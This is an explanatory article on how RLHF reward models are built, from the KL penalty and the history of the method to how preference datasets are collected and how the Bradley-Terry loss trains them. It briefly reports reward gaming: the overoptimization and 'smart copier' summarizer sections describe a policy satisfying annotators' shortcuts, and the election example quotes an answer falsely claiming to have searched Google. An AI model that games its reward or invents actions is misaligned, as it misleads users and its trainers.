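# Reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the preference data they are trained on

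## Why language models need a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by drawing one token after another. After a first round of training on a huge body of text, the model just continues whatever it reads. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, and RLHF is part of that further training. People compare answers to the same request, a second network (the reward model) learns from these comparisons to score any answer, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT in 2022, and other leading developers have used it extensively since.

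People could in principle judge the answers themselves. The reason for using a second network instead starts with what reinforcement learning assumes.

### Policy, action and reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It observes a state, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy assigns a probability to every possible action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy chooses at random. The training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to more reward, and after many rounds the heater goes on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Because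 nobody shows the agent a correct action, the reward alone defines the task.

Everything outside the agent is the environment, which determines the next state and also hands out the reward, as a video game keeps the player's score. With r_t for the reward at step t, the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designer treats the reward as a fixed part of the environment, and the algorithm can read it off at every step, for free, millions of times.

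### Text has no score

In RLHF, the language model is the policy, the prompt (the user's request) is the state, and one complete response is the action. The episode ends after that response, and the next prompt comes from a list regardless of what the model wrote. Researchers call this kind of one-step problem a bandit. There are no rewards to sum over time, so the task is to maximize the average of r(x, y), the reward for response y to prompt x. Some implementations treat each token as a step, but the reward still comes only at the end, for the whole response.

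Nothing supplies r when a language model finishes a task such as writing a letter of condolence. Researchers have written programs to stand in for the reward, such as ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared ROUGE with the choices of annotators, the people paid to compare responses. ROUGE matched the annotators' choices about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from an ordinary model. On pairs from the researchers' best models, the match fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance, so ROUGE became uninformative as the summaries improved.

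For some tasks, a program can check whether a response is correct. It can compare the final answer to a math problem with the known one, or run a piece of code against unit tests. This is called a verifiable reward, and Lambert describes how its share of training has grown. The open model Tülu 3 used it on roughly 10,000 prompts as a finishing step, while DeepSeek-R1 made it the main part of training. But a verifiable reward requires a result that a program can check. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) sorted the requests that OpenAI's customers were sending and found that about 57% were open-ended writing and brainstorming, and about 18% were classification and question answering. Those customers were using an early model, and people today probably bring much more code. Even so, a unit test can check whether a function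 runs, but not whether the explanation beside it would make sense to a beginner. Even DeepSeek-R1's training ends with a stage that combines verifiable rewards with reward models trained on preferences.

### The price of asking people every time

The obvious way to replace the missing score is to have a person read and score each response. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, for 256,000 episodes, each with one response to score. If each judgment took a minute, one person would need about 4,270 hours to score them all, or a little over two years of full-time work.

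A large company could pay for 4,270 annotator hours, and Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of hours to collect their comparisons. But 4,270 hours covers only one training run. The InstructGPT team trained three sizes of model in two variants each, which would require about 25,600 hours, not counting repeats of failed runs or tests of different settings.

The delays would be a bigger problem than the total amount of labeling. Training used batches of 512 responses and updated the policy after each one, so the policy could not generate the next batch until the previous one had been scored. With human scoring, training would stop 500 times, leaving the hardware idle for about 13 minutes each time, even with all of the project's 40 or so annotators working. Each judgment would also be used only once, for a response that the policy might never generate again.

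A reward model avoids these problems. It can score a response at any time in a single pass through a network, and researchers can reuse it. Ouyang and colleagues trained one reward model on annotators' rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, then used it in every training run for language models of every size.

### Comparing, scoring and writing

People still have to supply the judgments that the reward model learns from, and these are easier to combine if people pick the better of two responses instead of giving each a mark out of ten. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried absolute numbers early on and found that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently. Annotators can also differ in strictness. Suppose a strict annotator gives two responses 4 and 6, and a lenient one gives them 7 and 9. They agree about which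 is better, but when their marks are pooled, the lenient annotator's 7 for the worse response is higher than the strict annotator's 6 for the better one. Asking only which response is better avoids this problem because both annotators give the same answer.

A comparison carries less information than a good score because it leaves out how much better the winner was, but this seems to matter little in practice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested this on simulated robots and Atari games, where a program with access to the true reward could replace the human annotator. They fitted one reward model to comparisons and another to the exact reward totals. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the exact numbers were hard to fit. On the games, neither format was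 consistently better.

People can also write ideal responses for the model to imitate. This is useful, but demonstrating a task can take much more skill than judging it. Almost anyone can tell whether a simulated robot has done a backflip, but hardly anyone could control its joints to make it do one. The training objective is also a problem. Stiennon and colleagues point out that it treats inventing a fact the same as choosing a different synonym, because both depart from the example, and that it teaches the model to reproduce bad examples along with good ones. Imitation also aims only for the level of the people who wrote the examples, whereas training on comparisons can take a model beyond it.

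Judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, but not always. Catching a subtle error in a medical answer may take as much expertise as writing a correct one. Hurried annotators also judge by shortcuts, and the policy then learns to produce answers that satisfy those shortcuts.

### The three stages and the KL penalty

The standard method has three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the language model learns to imitate example responses, which covered about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT. In the second, annotators compare or rank several responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. In the third, the language model, now called the policy, generates responses to prompts that need no human labels (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), and the reward model scores each response. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization then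 makes the policy more likely to produce the responses that scored better than expected. Developers can repeat the last two stages using comparisons of the new policy's responses. Direct preference optimization, a later method, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

The third stage needs a brake. The reward model has learned from a limited range of responses, and its numbers mean little for text of a very different kind. A policy that chases them without restraint reaches overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. So the algorithm maximizes a reduced reward:

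R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy in training assigns to response y given prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over responses sampled from the policy in training, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. It is zero when the policies are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

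Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B, which the starting policy writes equally often. If training raises A to 90%, the KL divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

If the starting policy had written A only 1% of the time, raising that to 90% would come to 3.82 nats. The penalty is largest for responses that the starting policy would almost never have written.

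Suppose the reward model now gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, and the policy again starts by choosing each half the time. With β = 1, choosing A 90% of the time raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9 but incurs a penalty of 0.368, for a net of 0.532. At 99%, the net is only 0.353, less than the 0.5 the policy had before training. The net is highest when the policy chooses A about 73% of the time. With β = 0.02, the value in InstructGPT, the penalty at 99% is only about 0.01, so the policy learns to choose A almost every time.

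Real policies move much further from their starting point than this, because a response has many tokens. Stiennon and colleagues' smaller final policy ended up 18 nats away. Over a summary of 45 tokens, that is 0.4 nats per token, so each token the policy chose was typically about 1.5 times as likely as before. The penalty also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response.

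### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

People had trained programs by feedback before 2017, mostly on small problems. Christiano and colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, combined the idea with deep neural networks. Their agents never saw the true reward. Annotators watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took them three to five seconds. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, the results were mixed. In the racing game Enduro the agent did better than one trained by a comparable algorithm on the game's own score, because annotators gave credit for any progress toward passing other cars; in Qbert it never got past the first level. (Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.)

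The experiments each took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The backflip is the better example because nobody had a reward function for it. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, using a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They trained it to continue stories in a cheerful tone with only 5,000 judgments, each a choice of the best of four continuations, and annotators then preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 judgments, the model had become what the researchers call a "smart copier". It copied 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts, and 98% for news articles, whole from the source. Annotators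 still preferred these summaries to the human-written references, by 96% to 4% on Reddit. The researchers took this as a warning that the judgments did not measure the quality they had in mind. Annotators had probably rewarded copying because it is quick to check and keeps a summary accurate.

Stiennon and colleagues made the next attempt at summaries more carefully, using larger models, training their annotators closely and collecting 64,832 comparisons. Annotators preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to those Reddit users had written for their own posts 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained by imitation alone. Some of the advantage came from the RLHF models' longer summaries, but with length held equal, annotators still preferred those of the 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65% of the time. That model also summarized news articles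 almost as well as a model trained on news summaries, without having trained on any.

This result shows that comparisons beat imitation of the available data, but it does not show that they would beat imitation on the same budget. The imitation models learned from whatever Reddit users happened to write, while the RLHF models benefited from thousands of hours of paid human work. A fair test would have spent the same hours on writing excellent summaries to imitate, which the team could not afford.

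With InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to nearly anything customers typed. Annotators preferred responses from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was not trained this way. When the two models were the same size, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. OpenAI released ChatGPT within the year, using the same method with small changes to how it collected the data.

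| Work | Human judgments | Training episodes | Hours to judge every episode, at a minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style | 5,000 | 2,000,000 | 33,300 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 60,000 | 2,000,000 | 33,300 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 | 1,000,000 | 16,700 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | rankings for 33,207 prompts | 256,000 | 4,270 |

The number of human judgments per episode grew as the tasks got broader, though partly because the later runs were shorter. The style experiments used one judgment for every 400 episodes. InstructGPT used one for every eight, and each was a ranking of four to nine responses, which surely took longer than a minute.

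## How preference data are collected

A reward model learns about annotators' preferences only from the comparisons in its training set, which depend on many small practical decisions. Four collections show how differently teams have made these decisions. OpenAI has not released its data for InstructGPT, nor Meta its data for the Llama 2 chat models. Anthropic released the data behind an early assistant, and the chipmaker Nvidia has released a series of datasets called HelpSteer.

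### Choosing the prompts

OpenAI's annotators wrote the first prompts for InstructGPT because customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked the annotators for three kinds of prompts: any task they could think of, an instruction with several worked examples, and tasks matching the uses that customers had named when they applied for access. OpenAI then put early InstructGPT models on the Playground, a web page where customers could try models, and most of the later data came from the prompts they typed there. Customers there saw a recurring notice that OpenAI might train on what they wrote.

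The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts, of which 26,584 came from customers and 6,623 from annotators. Another 17,887 were used for validation. The team removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, took no more than 200 from any user, and filtered personal information out of the training prompts. It also assigned all of each user's prompts to the same set, because one customer may send dozens of variants of the same prompt, and a random split would have tested the reward model on near copies of its training examples. About 96% of the prompts were in English, and half of the reward model's prompts had 64 tokens or fewer.

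Anthropic and Meta had annotators write the prompts as they went along. Anthropic let annotators ask for help with anything that involved only text (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Meta reports in *Llama 2* (2023) that it had annotators compare just two responses at a time mainly to get more varied prompts, presumably because quick judgments leave time to write more of them.

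At Nvidia, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) took over 95% of the prompts for *HelpSteer2* from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users post their conversations. They kept only the users' messages, because providers' terms often forbid using a model's responses to build a competing model. They sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics and drew evenly from each. They also had a language model rate each prompt's complexity on five levels, and gave the most complex level double weight.

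Annotators' abilities limit which prompts a preference dataset can include. HelpSteer2's annotators were English speakers in the United States with no expertise in programming, so the team removed prompts in other languages and prompts containing code. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) included both in *HelpSteer3-Preference* and hired annotators who could judge them. Code makes up 22% of that dataset, and languages other than English make up 20%.

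### Sampling the responses

Annotators can only express a useful preference if the responses differ. For Llama 2, Meta drew the two responses from different variants of the model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. For HelpSteer3-Preference, two different models out of a pool of 17 answered each prompt. HelpSteer2 used mostly Nvidia's own models, but people wrote 5.9% of the responses. It also used two responses per prompt, down from four in the first HelpSteer, so that annotators had less to keep in mind.

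The source of the responses also determines their quality. Anthropic collected its data in three portions. The first contains 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, with responses from a 52-billion-parameter model that had not yet gone through RLHF. The second contains 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons, with responses that an early reward model had selected as the best of (usually) 16. The third contains 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, with responses from RLHF policies. The later portions contain more pairs in which both responses are good, which a reward model needs to keep distinguishing between responses as the policy improves.

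In *Preference Data*, Lambert calls comparisons on-policy when the responses come from the model being trained or a close relative of it, and considers these the best kind to have. InstructGPT's comparisons were on-policy in this loose sense, since most came from the supervised fine-tuned models and some from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. By contrast, anyone who downloads HelpSteer3-Preference to train their own model gets comparisons between responses from other models.

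### Instructions

Instructions for annotators range from a few lines to long documents full of borderline cases. Anthropic mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and gave them examples as a guide. In one example, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. It is terrible for the assistant to quote a fare of $317 for October 8, because it has no access to fares. It is good for the assistant to say only that it cannot search the internet, and better to also suggest a search engine and add that such tickets probably cost a few hundred dollars.

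OpenAI's instructions defined what made a response helpful, truthful and harmless. In close calls, annotators were to choose the response they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. The criteria can conflict, for instance when a user asks for something dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, since these were what the team really cared about. The reward model was therefore trained on different priorities from those annotators used to judge the finished policy. The team knew this and left it for later work, because putting harmlessness first in training would have meant deciding what the model should refuse to do.

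For HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators who evaluated code also had to check whether a program had enough comments and followed an established style. Annotators could look up facts with a search engine, but Nvidia barred them from using AI tools.

### Finding and training annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Candidates took a four-part screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked responses, wrote responses to sensitive prompts, and said for which topics or cultural groups they could recognize offensive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own answers on the first two parts and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the third. They included the fourth part because they wanted a team that could speak for different groups but could not legally hire by demographic criteria.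 The contractors they hired received training and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

Anthropic hardly tested its annotators' judgment. It began on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where roughly 20 people were producing about 80% of the data. The researchers read these people's conversations and kept those who wrote well and raised varied topics, expecting them to be better judges too. Hires from Upwork brought the group to about 30 regulars. A later check of a sample gave little support to that expectation, since researchers and annotators agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, a rate Bai and colleagues call poor.

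Nvidia used more annotators for each successive HelpSteer dataset and later required them to have relevant qualifications. The first dataset, HelpSteer (2023), used about 200 annotators, HelpSteer2 used about 1,000, and HelpSteer3-Preference used more than 6,400 in 77 countries and regions. For HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science prompts, software engineering experience to judge code, and fluency in the language to judge prompts in languages other than English.

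### The interface and the answer scale

InstructGPT annotators evaluated responses on two screens. On the first, they rated one response at a time from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it followed the instruction or gave harmful advice. On the second, they ranked all four to nine responses to the prompt, and the reward model was trained on these rankings.

Ranking is an efficient use of an annotator's reading time. Whoever ranks K responses settles K(K − 1)/2 pairs at once:

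K = 4: 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 comparisons

K = 9: 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 comparisons

The 33,207 training prompts therefore gave between 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus any ties. But 36 comparisons from one ranking contain much less information than 36 separate judgments. A person can always put nine items in order with 19 well-chosen pairwise decisions, and the other 17 then follow, because if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C. Separate judgments could also reveal that someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which a ranking rules out. Splitting a ranking into pairs also discards how far apart two items were ranked, since first against ninth and first against second each become one comparison.

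The simplest way to compare two responses is a forced choice between A and B, which is fast and produces labels in the form the reward model needs. Most teams also ask how strong the preference is. On a five-point scale, 1 means A is much better, 2 means A is better, 3 is a tie, 4 means B is better, and 5 means B is much better. Anthropic used an eight-point scale, with four strengths on each side and no midpoint. Meta forced a choice and then asked whether the chosen response was significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". Nvidia's preference datasets use three strengths on each side, plus an option for cases where neither response is valid.

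Teams disagree about whether to let annotators mark ties. OpenAI encouraged annotators to mark them and dropped the tied pairs before training. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, left out the option so that annotators would look harder for small differences instead of staying neutral. Ties seem to occur even without a tie option. Anthropic's interface had no tie button, but the instructions told annotators to press one of the middle buttons when two responses were equally good, and the team discarded every comparison of the weakest strength. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 22% of the pairs averaged out to no preference across several annotators, and the team also excluded these from training.

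A binary label omits, most importantly, how strongly the annotator preferred one response. Meta's results suggest that this matters, since its helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotator on 80.7% of held-out comparisons where the annotator had rated the chosen response significantly better, but on 54.7% where the difference was negligible. Training on binary labels gives both kinds of comparison equal weight. Anthropic accepted this, while Meta used the strength ratings in training its reward model.

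Recorded preference strengths can be hard to interpret, though. In HelpSteer3-Preference, ratings for general, science and code prompts cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while ratings for multilingual prompts cluster around no difference. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the first three groups, and Translated, a translation company, supplied those for the last. Wang and colleagues suspect that one company had trained its annotators to give firmer judgments, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, which would make the responses more alike.

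Annotators can also give absolute ratings, scoring each response on its own. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. These ratings show whether a response is good, which a comparison cannot. In 35% of Meta's safety comparisons, both responses were unsafe, but a binary label alone would still mark one as preferred, so Meta recorded safety separately. The five attributes also help explain why one response is better, for example because it is correct and not just long.

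Ratings are coarse, however. Nvidia collected both ratings and direct comparisons for the same pairs of responses. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators who compared them directly still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Deriving comparisons by subtracting one rating from the other would lose all of those pairs. Wang and colleagues report that in early experiments, comparisons derived from ratings trained worse reward models than comparisons collected directly. They think people who rate responses one at a time don't look for the differences that matter in a direct comparison.

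### Conversations, and who should judge them

Most people talk to a chatbot for more than one turn, so a reward model also has to score responses late in a conversation. Anthropic's annotators chatted with the model and saw two responses at every turn. They picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons. The "prompt" in each comparison is the whole conversation up to that point, including the responses the annotator had picked earlier.

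This makes the comparisons depend on one another. In the helpfulness task, annotators always continued from the better response, so conversations improved. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response, so conversations got worse. Bai and colleagues wanted to see how far a model could be pushed toward harmful behavior, but they later thought this difference between the tasks had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to have annotators pick the better response in both tasks.

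For Anthropic and Meta, the person who wrote the prompt also judged the responses. The same is true of *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a public website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. People who write their own prompts know what they meant to ask, but OpenAI's annotators were mostly judging strangers' prompts and had to guess the intention, or skip the prompt if it was too unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the guesses may sometimes have been wrong.

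People who judge responses to their own prompts may favor one that flatters them or shares their opinion. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with asking whether someone else should judge the responses, and treats the question as unresolved. The answer probably depends on the prompt. Someone who needs a cover letter can choose well between two drafts, but someone asking whether their own political argument holds up is a poor judge of the replies.

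Separate judges also make live conversation impractical, because the prompt writer would have to wait for a judgment before each new message. Nvidia avoided this by reusing old conversations. It kept the user's messages, had its pool of models write new responses for the earlier turns, and asked annotators to compare responses only for the last turn. The user's second message was therefore written in reply to a response that had been replaced, but the team read about a hundred of these conversations and judged that unnatural ones were rare.

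### Checking and combining the labels

Data-labeling projects usually check annotators by mixing in items that researchers have already labeled and comparing the answers. Anthropic found this hard to do because every conversation was new. It tried having annotators review each other's work instead, but people who wrote about difficult subjects got lower agreement scores because their responses were harder to choose between. Selecting for agreement would have penalized some of the more valuable contributors. The team did not filter by agreement and relied on the volume and variety of the data.

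Meta left out every safety comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

Nvidia's method is to have three to five people judge every pair and then discard a lot. For HelpSteer2-Preference, the team coded the answers from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better), kept the three that lay closest together, and rounded their average. A few cases show how this works:

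- Answers of −2, −1, −1 and 2. The closest three are −2, −1 and −1, which average −1.33. The label is −1, so Response 1 is slightly better, and the fourth annotator's opinion disappears.
- Answers of −1, −1 and 1. The average is −0.33, which rounds to 0. The pair is a tie and does not go into training.
- Answers of −3, −1, 2 and 3. Even the closest three (−1, 2 and 3) are four points apart. The limit is two, so the team drops the pair.

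The limit removed about 10% of the pairs, and removing ties as well left 7,118. The team measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 0 means people agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw answers, 0.843 after outliers and disputed pairs were removed, and 0.878 after ties were removed too. HelpSteer3-Preference used similar filters and reached 0.890.

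Agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878 because the team removed the disagreements and then measured what remained. The raw figure is therefore the better guide to how far annotators agree about two responses, while the filtered figure describes how clean the training data are. Cleaner data may well train a better reward model, but the filtering does not separate disagreements caused by careless annotators from those caused by prompts on which reasonable people differ.

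Agreement among HelpSteer2's annotators rose partly because the rating process improved and partly because the team discarded ratings that disagreed. Agreement on helpfulness started at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines (annotators had been unsure, for instance, how to rate a response to an unclear prompt), removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest, and kept only the three closest ratings for each response. Dropping disputed pairs raised it to 0.791. In total, the team discarded about half of the annotations.

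### Delivery in batches

Comparisons usually arrive in weekly batches, so a team can use the early batches to correct the later ones. Lambert says a typical contract lasts six weeks. Teams spend the first weeks mostly on calibration and discard more of those batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

Weekly delivery also lets the model change during collection. As batches came in, Meta trained a new reward model, used it to train the next version of Llama 2's chat model, and gave annotators responses from that version to compare. It trained five versions this way. Without fresh comparisons, the reward model's accuracy would have dropped quickly as the chat model's responses moved away from those in the reward model's training data. Anthropic updated its models about once a week for five weeks. Its annotators also changed over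 the project, and Bai and colleagues warn that the annotators' work probably got better, which makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the updated models.

### What the stored record contains

One comparison from a public Anthropic test set, reprinted by Bai and colleagues, shows what a finished preference record contains. Researchers wrote both responses and chose the label themselves, instead of sampling responses from a model and having annotators compare them, but the record has the same parts as any other.

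The prompt is a request for help understanding how US presidential elections work. One response is a statement that the model doesn't know, with a suggestion to try Google. The other opens with a claim to have searched Google, followed by two fluent paragraphs on the Electoral College. These contain several mistakes, including a total of 270 electors, which is the number needed to win (there are 538 in all). The researchers marked the first response as better because it is honest.

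The stored comparison contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response, but not the reason for the choice. Taken alone, it is consistent with the lesson that a response should not invent facts or pretend to have searched the web, but equally consistent with a preference for short responses or for refusing to answer. Only many other comparisons, in which the more honest response is the longer one, can separate these explanations. Anthropic's reward models strongly preferred the response with the mistakes, so they had evidently not learned the intended lesson.

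HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference include a sentence or two from each annotator explaining their choice. In the election example, this would show whether the annotator chose the response for its honesty or its brevity. But the standard training method uses only the binary label, so the explanations help people who inspect the data more than they help the reward model.

The two licenses in the table both allow commercial use.

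| Dataset | Size | Who judged | Format | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings for 33,207 training prompts | About 40 screened contractors | Ranking of 4 to 9 responses, ties allowed | Not released |
| Anthropic 2022, Bai and colleagues | About 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness | Annotators from Mechanical Turk and Upwork, about 30 of them regulars | Eight-point scale, reduced to a binary choice | MIT |
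| Meta's data for *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 comparisons | Annotators who also wrote the prompts | Forced choice with four strengths | Not released |
| HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues | 10,681 prompts with two rated responses each | About 1,000 US annotators, at least three per response | Marks from 0 to 4 on five attributes | CC-BY-4.0 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues | 7,118 comparisons after filtering | Usually three to five annotators per pair | Three strengths per side, no tie | CC-BY-4.0 |
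| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues | 40,476 comparisons, including ties | Over 6,400 annotators, three to five per pair | Three strengths per side, no tie | CC-BY-4.0 |

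## How a reward model is trained on comparisons

A comparison records which response was preferred but contains no scores. To derive scores from comparisons, developers assume a particular relation between scores and choices. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this relation in 1952, in a paper on ranking things by comparing them in pairs.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a strength p, which is a positive number. The probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is item i's share of their combined strength:

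P(i preferred to j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. A neural network can produce negative numbers as easily as positive ones, so it is convenient to write each strength as p = e^r, where the score r can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i) then gives

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j)

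The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 between the scores means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

Training looks for the network parameters that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible, a principle called maximum likelihood. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and changing the sign turns it into something to minimize. Each comparison then adds

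loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Lambert's *Reward Modeling* gives the full derivation and notes that some papers write the same loss as ln(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)).

### One comparison with either label

Suppose the reward model currently gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4, and the annotator preferred A.

gap = 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8

probability of the annotator's choice = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69

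loss = −ln 0.69 = 0.37

Training changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(gap)), or −0.31 here, so the update pushes A's score up and B's score down. The slope with respect to each score has the same size, 0.31.

If the annotator had preferred B, the gap would be −0.8, the probability of the recorded choice would be 0.31, and the loss would be 1.17. The push would be 0.69, in the opposite direction. A label that contradicts the model's scores pushes more than twice as hard as one that agrees with them, and the ratio grows quickly as the gap widens. When the scores are 5 apart, the push is 0.007 for an agreeing label and 0.993 for a contradicting one.

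The push is nearly 1 when the model's scores strongly disagree with the label, and about 0.5 when the two scores are similar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the push as largest for pairs with similar scores, which is true only among pairs the model already ranks the way the label does. A large push helps when the model is mistaken, but if the annotator clicked the wrong button on an easy pair, the bad label gets close to the largest weight a comparison can have.

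When annotators disagree about a pair, the loss is lowest at a finite gap between the two scores. If seven out of ten prefer A, the minimum is where σ(gap) = 0.7, which puts A's score about 0.85 above B's. If all ten prefer A, the loss has no minimum, because widening the gap always reduces it a little further, and the formula sets no limit on how far apart the scores can move.

### The network and its starting point

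At each token, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Its output layer converts that list into a score for every possible next token. To build a reward model, developers replace this layer with one that converts the list into a single number. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the list has 4,096 entries (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*), so the new layer needs only 4,096 weights. In practice, training adjusts the whole network. If it adjusted only the new layer, it would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the lists for the two responses being compared.

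The score comes from the last token because this kind of language model reads from left to right, so only the list of numbers at the last token depends on the entire response. The network reads the prompt with each response separately, and only the loss combines the two scores. After training, the model can therefore score a single response on its own, as reinforcement learning requires.

The new layer starts untrained, but the rest of the network comes from an existing language model. InstructGPT's final reward model started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public datasets, mainly of question answering. Ouyang and colleagues say this was mostly for historical reasons, and that plain GPT-3 or a supervised fine-tuned model worked about as well. The starting model mattered more in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where Wang and colleagues at Nvidia got better reward models from the instruction-following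 version of Llama 3.1 70B than from its base version or Nvidia's own 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4.

Reward models range from about 350 million to more than 70 billion parameters, and larger ones usually generalize better. However, OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for its 175-billion-parameter policy. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable. The instability was a particular problem because the team also used the reward model as the starting point for the value function, a network that estimates how much reward the policy can expect. In early experiments, the 6-billion-parameter model led to equally strong policies and required far less compute.

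Developers usually go through the comparisons only once. Ouyang and colleagues could change the learning rate by up to 50% with little effect, but a second pass quickly raised the loss on held-out comparisons, even though they ran supervised fine-tuning for 16 passes. A binary label carries at most one bit of information, and a network with billions of parameters can easily memorize which response won in each pair. Once it has, widening the gap between their scores lowers the training loss further without helping the model score new responses.

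### Keeping a ranking together

InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each response appeared in up to eight comparisons. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfit within a single pass because it was updated on the same response up to eight times.

The solution was to treat all the comparisons from a prompt as one batch element. The network scores each of the nine responses once, the loss is averaged over all 36 pairs, and the parameters are updated once. Accuracy on held-out comparisons improved greatly. The method also takes less computation, because the network processes nine responses instead of the 72 it would process if it handled each pair separately.

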